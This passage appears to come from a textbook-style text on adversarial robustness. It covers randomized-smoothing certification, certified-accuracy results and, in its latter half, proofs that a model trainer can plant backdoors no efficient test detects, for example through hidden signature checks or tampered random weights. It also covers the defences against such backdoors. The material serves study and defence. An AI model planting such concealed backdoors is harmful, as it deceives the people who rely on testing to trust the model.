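The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so the classifier's gradients can be zero, random or wrong without affecting the result. But the noise must leave the picture recognisable, or the classifier will not give the same answer often enough.

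Nobody can compute the exact probability for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then another 100,000 to calculate p, a lower confidence bound on that class's probability. If the network assigns about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies to the guessed class, p is 0.9. If p is one half or less, the certifier abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies are assigned to the guessed class, p stays slightly below 1, which limits the radius to about 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

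They set the chance of a false certificate at no more than 0.1% per picture. Over 10,000 pictures, a certifier would therefore issue at most ten false certificates on average.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original classifier run without noise. It ensures that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. A deployed system usually takes far fewer samples than certification does, because certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while a vote over 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. An attacker may be able to make that smaller vote so close that the system abstains, even within the certified radius.

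An ℓ2 certificate implies only a small ℓ∞ certificate. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to about 3/255 in each input value, well short of the usual 8/255. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that this kind of conversion can match the best certified ℓ∞ results.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

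Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly and for which a certifier proves that no change within the required radius alters the classification. For the same model, norm and budget, it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report some of the best results for networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit in *LipNeXt*. They trained models with up to two billion parameters and used extra synthetic images for CIFAR-10. The table compares their results with an early result for smoothing. All budgets are in the ℓ2 norm.

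| Method | Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7 | 68.6 |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57 | 37 |

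At a budget of 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing did better in 2019 than LipNeXt does now, but smoothing's guarantee is probabilistic and its certification is much slower. Smoothing has improved since then. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models as highly effective for removing the noise before classification. DiffPure uses similar components, but smoothing also takes a vote across noisy copies of the input and provides a proof.

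The 81.7% for CIFAR-10 is not comparable with the leading AutoAttack result of 73.71% on the same dataset, because that test allows ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, which can be about 12 times as long as the 0.14 certified here.

### Hidden vulnerabilities that no efficient test detects

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on what testing can reveal. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans, then has to decide whether the model is safe. The company has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application.

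Their first construction works for any classifier if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which most modern cryptography assumes. The company adds code that checks the input's least significant digits for a digital signature. Only the key holder can produce a valid signature, so a tester who queries the model cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor. Someone who reads the model's code might notice the check, though.

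A tester cannot detect the second construction even with all the weights and training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company trains the rest of the network honestly and tampers only with the random numbers. For cosine neurons, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For ReLU neurons, it assumes that a small, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph is hard to find.

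Suppose an honest training method produces a robust model, and a dishonest version produces one in which every input has a nearby adversarial example. A certifier that never issues a false certificate cannot certify the dishonest model. If no efficient test can tell the two models apart, such a certifier, if efficient, must almost always fail to certify the honest model too.

The theorem does not invalidate any correct certificate. If every layer of a network stays within its Lipschitz limit, nobody can have planted a damaging change smaller than the certified radius. But some robust models may be impossible to certify efficiently, so designers who want certificates have to choose models that allow them.

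The result for testers with full access is also limited in scope. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the lattice-based construction, an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. The paper extends undetectability to some deep networks, but for a different kind of adversarial example, in which a large change to the input barely affects the output.

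The trainer also needs more control than an outsider usually gets by slipping bad examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor cannot have this kind of protection if the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned data. If a model can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it the same way.

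Ordinary testing is still useful because the masking in defences such as distillation and DiffPure involved no secret key, and known attacks exposed it. The theorem matters most when a buyer relies on testing to approve a model from a trainer they do not trust. A buyer can rule out tampering with the randomness by training the model themselves, or by supplying the random numbers and verifying the training.

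Some remedies work without detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's outputs over noisy inputs removes the effect of planted changes much smaller than the noise. A trainer who knows the noise level can plant a larger change, and adding enough noise to counter it may make the model useless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that queries to the model are sometimes enough to weaken or remove a backdoor, depending on how the correct labels vary with the input.
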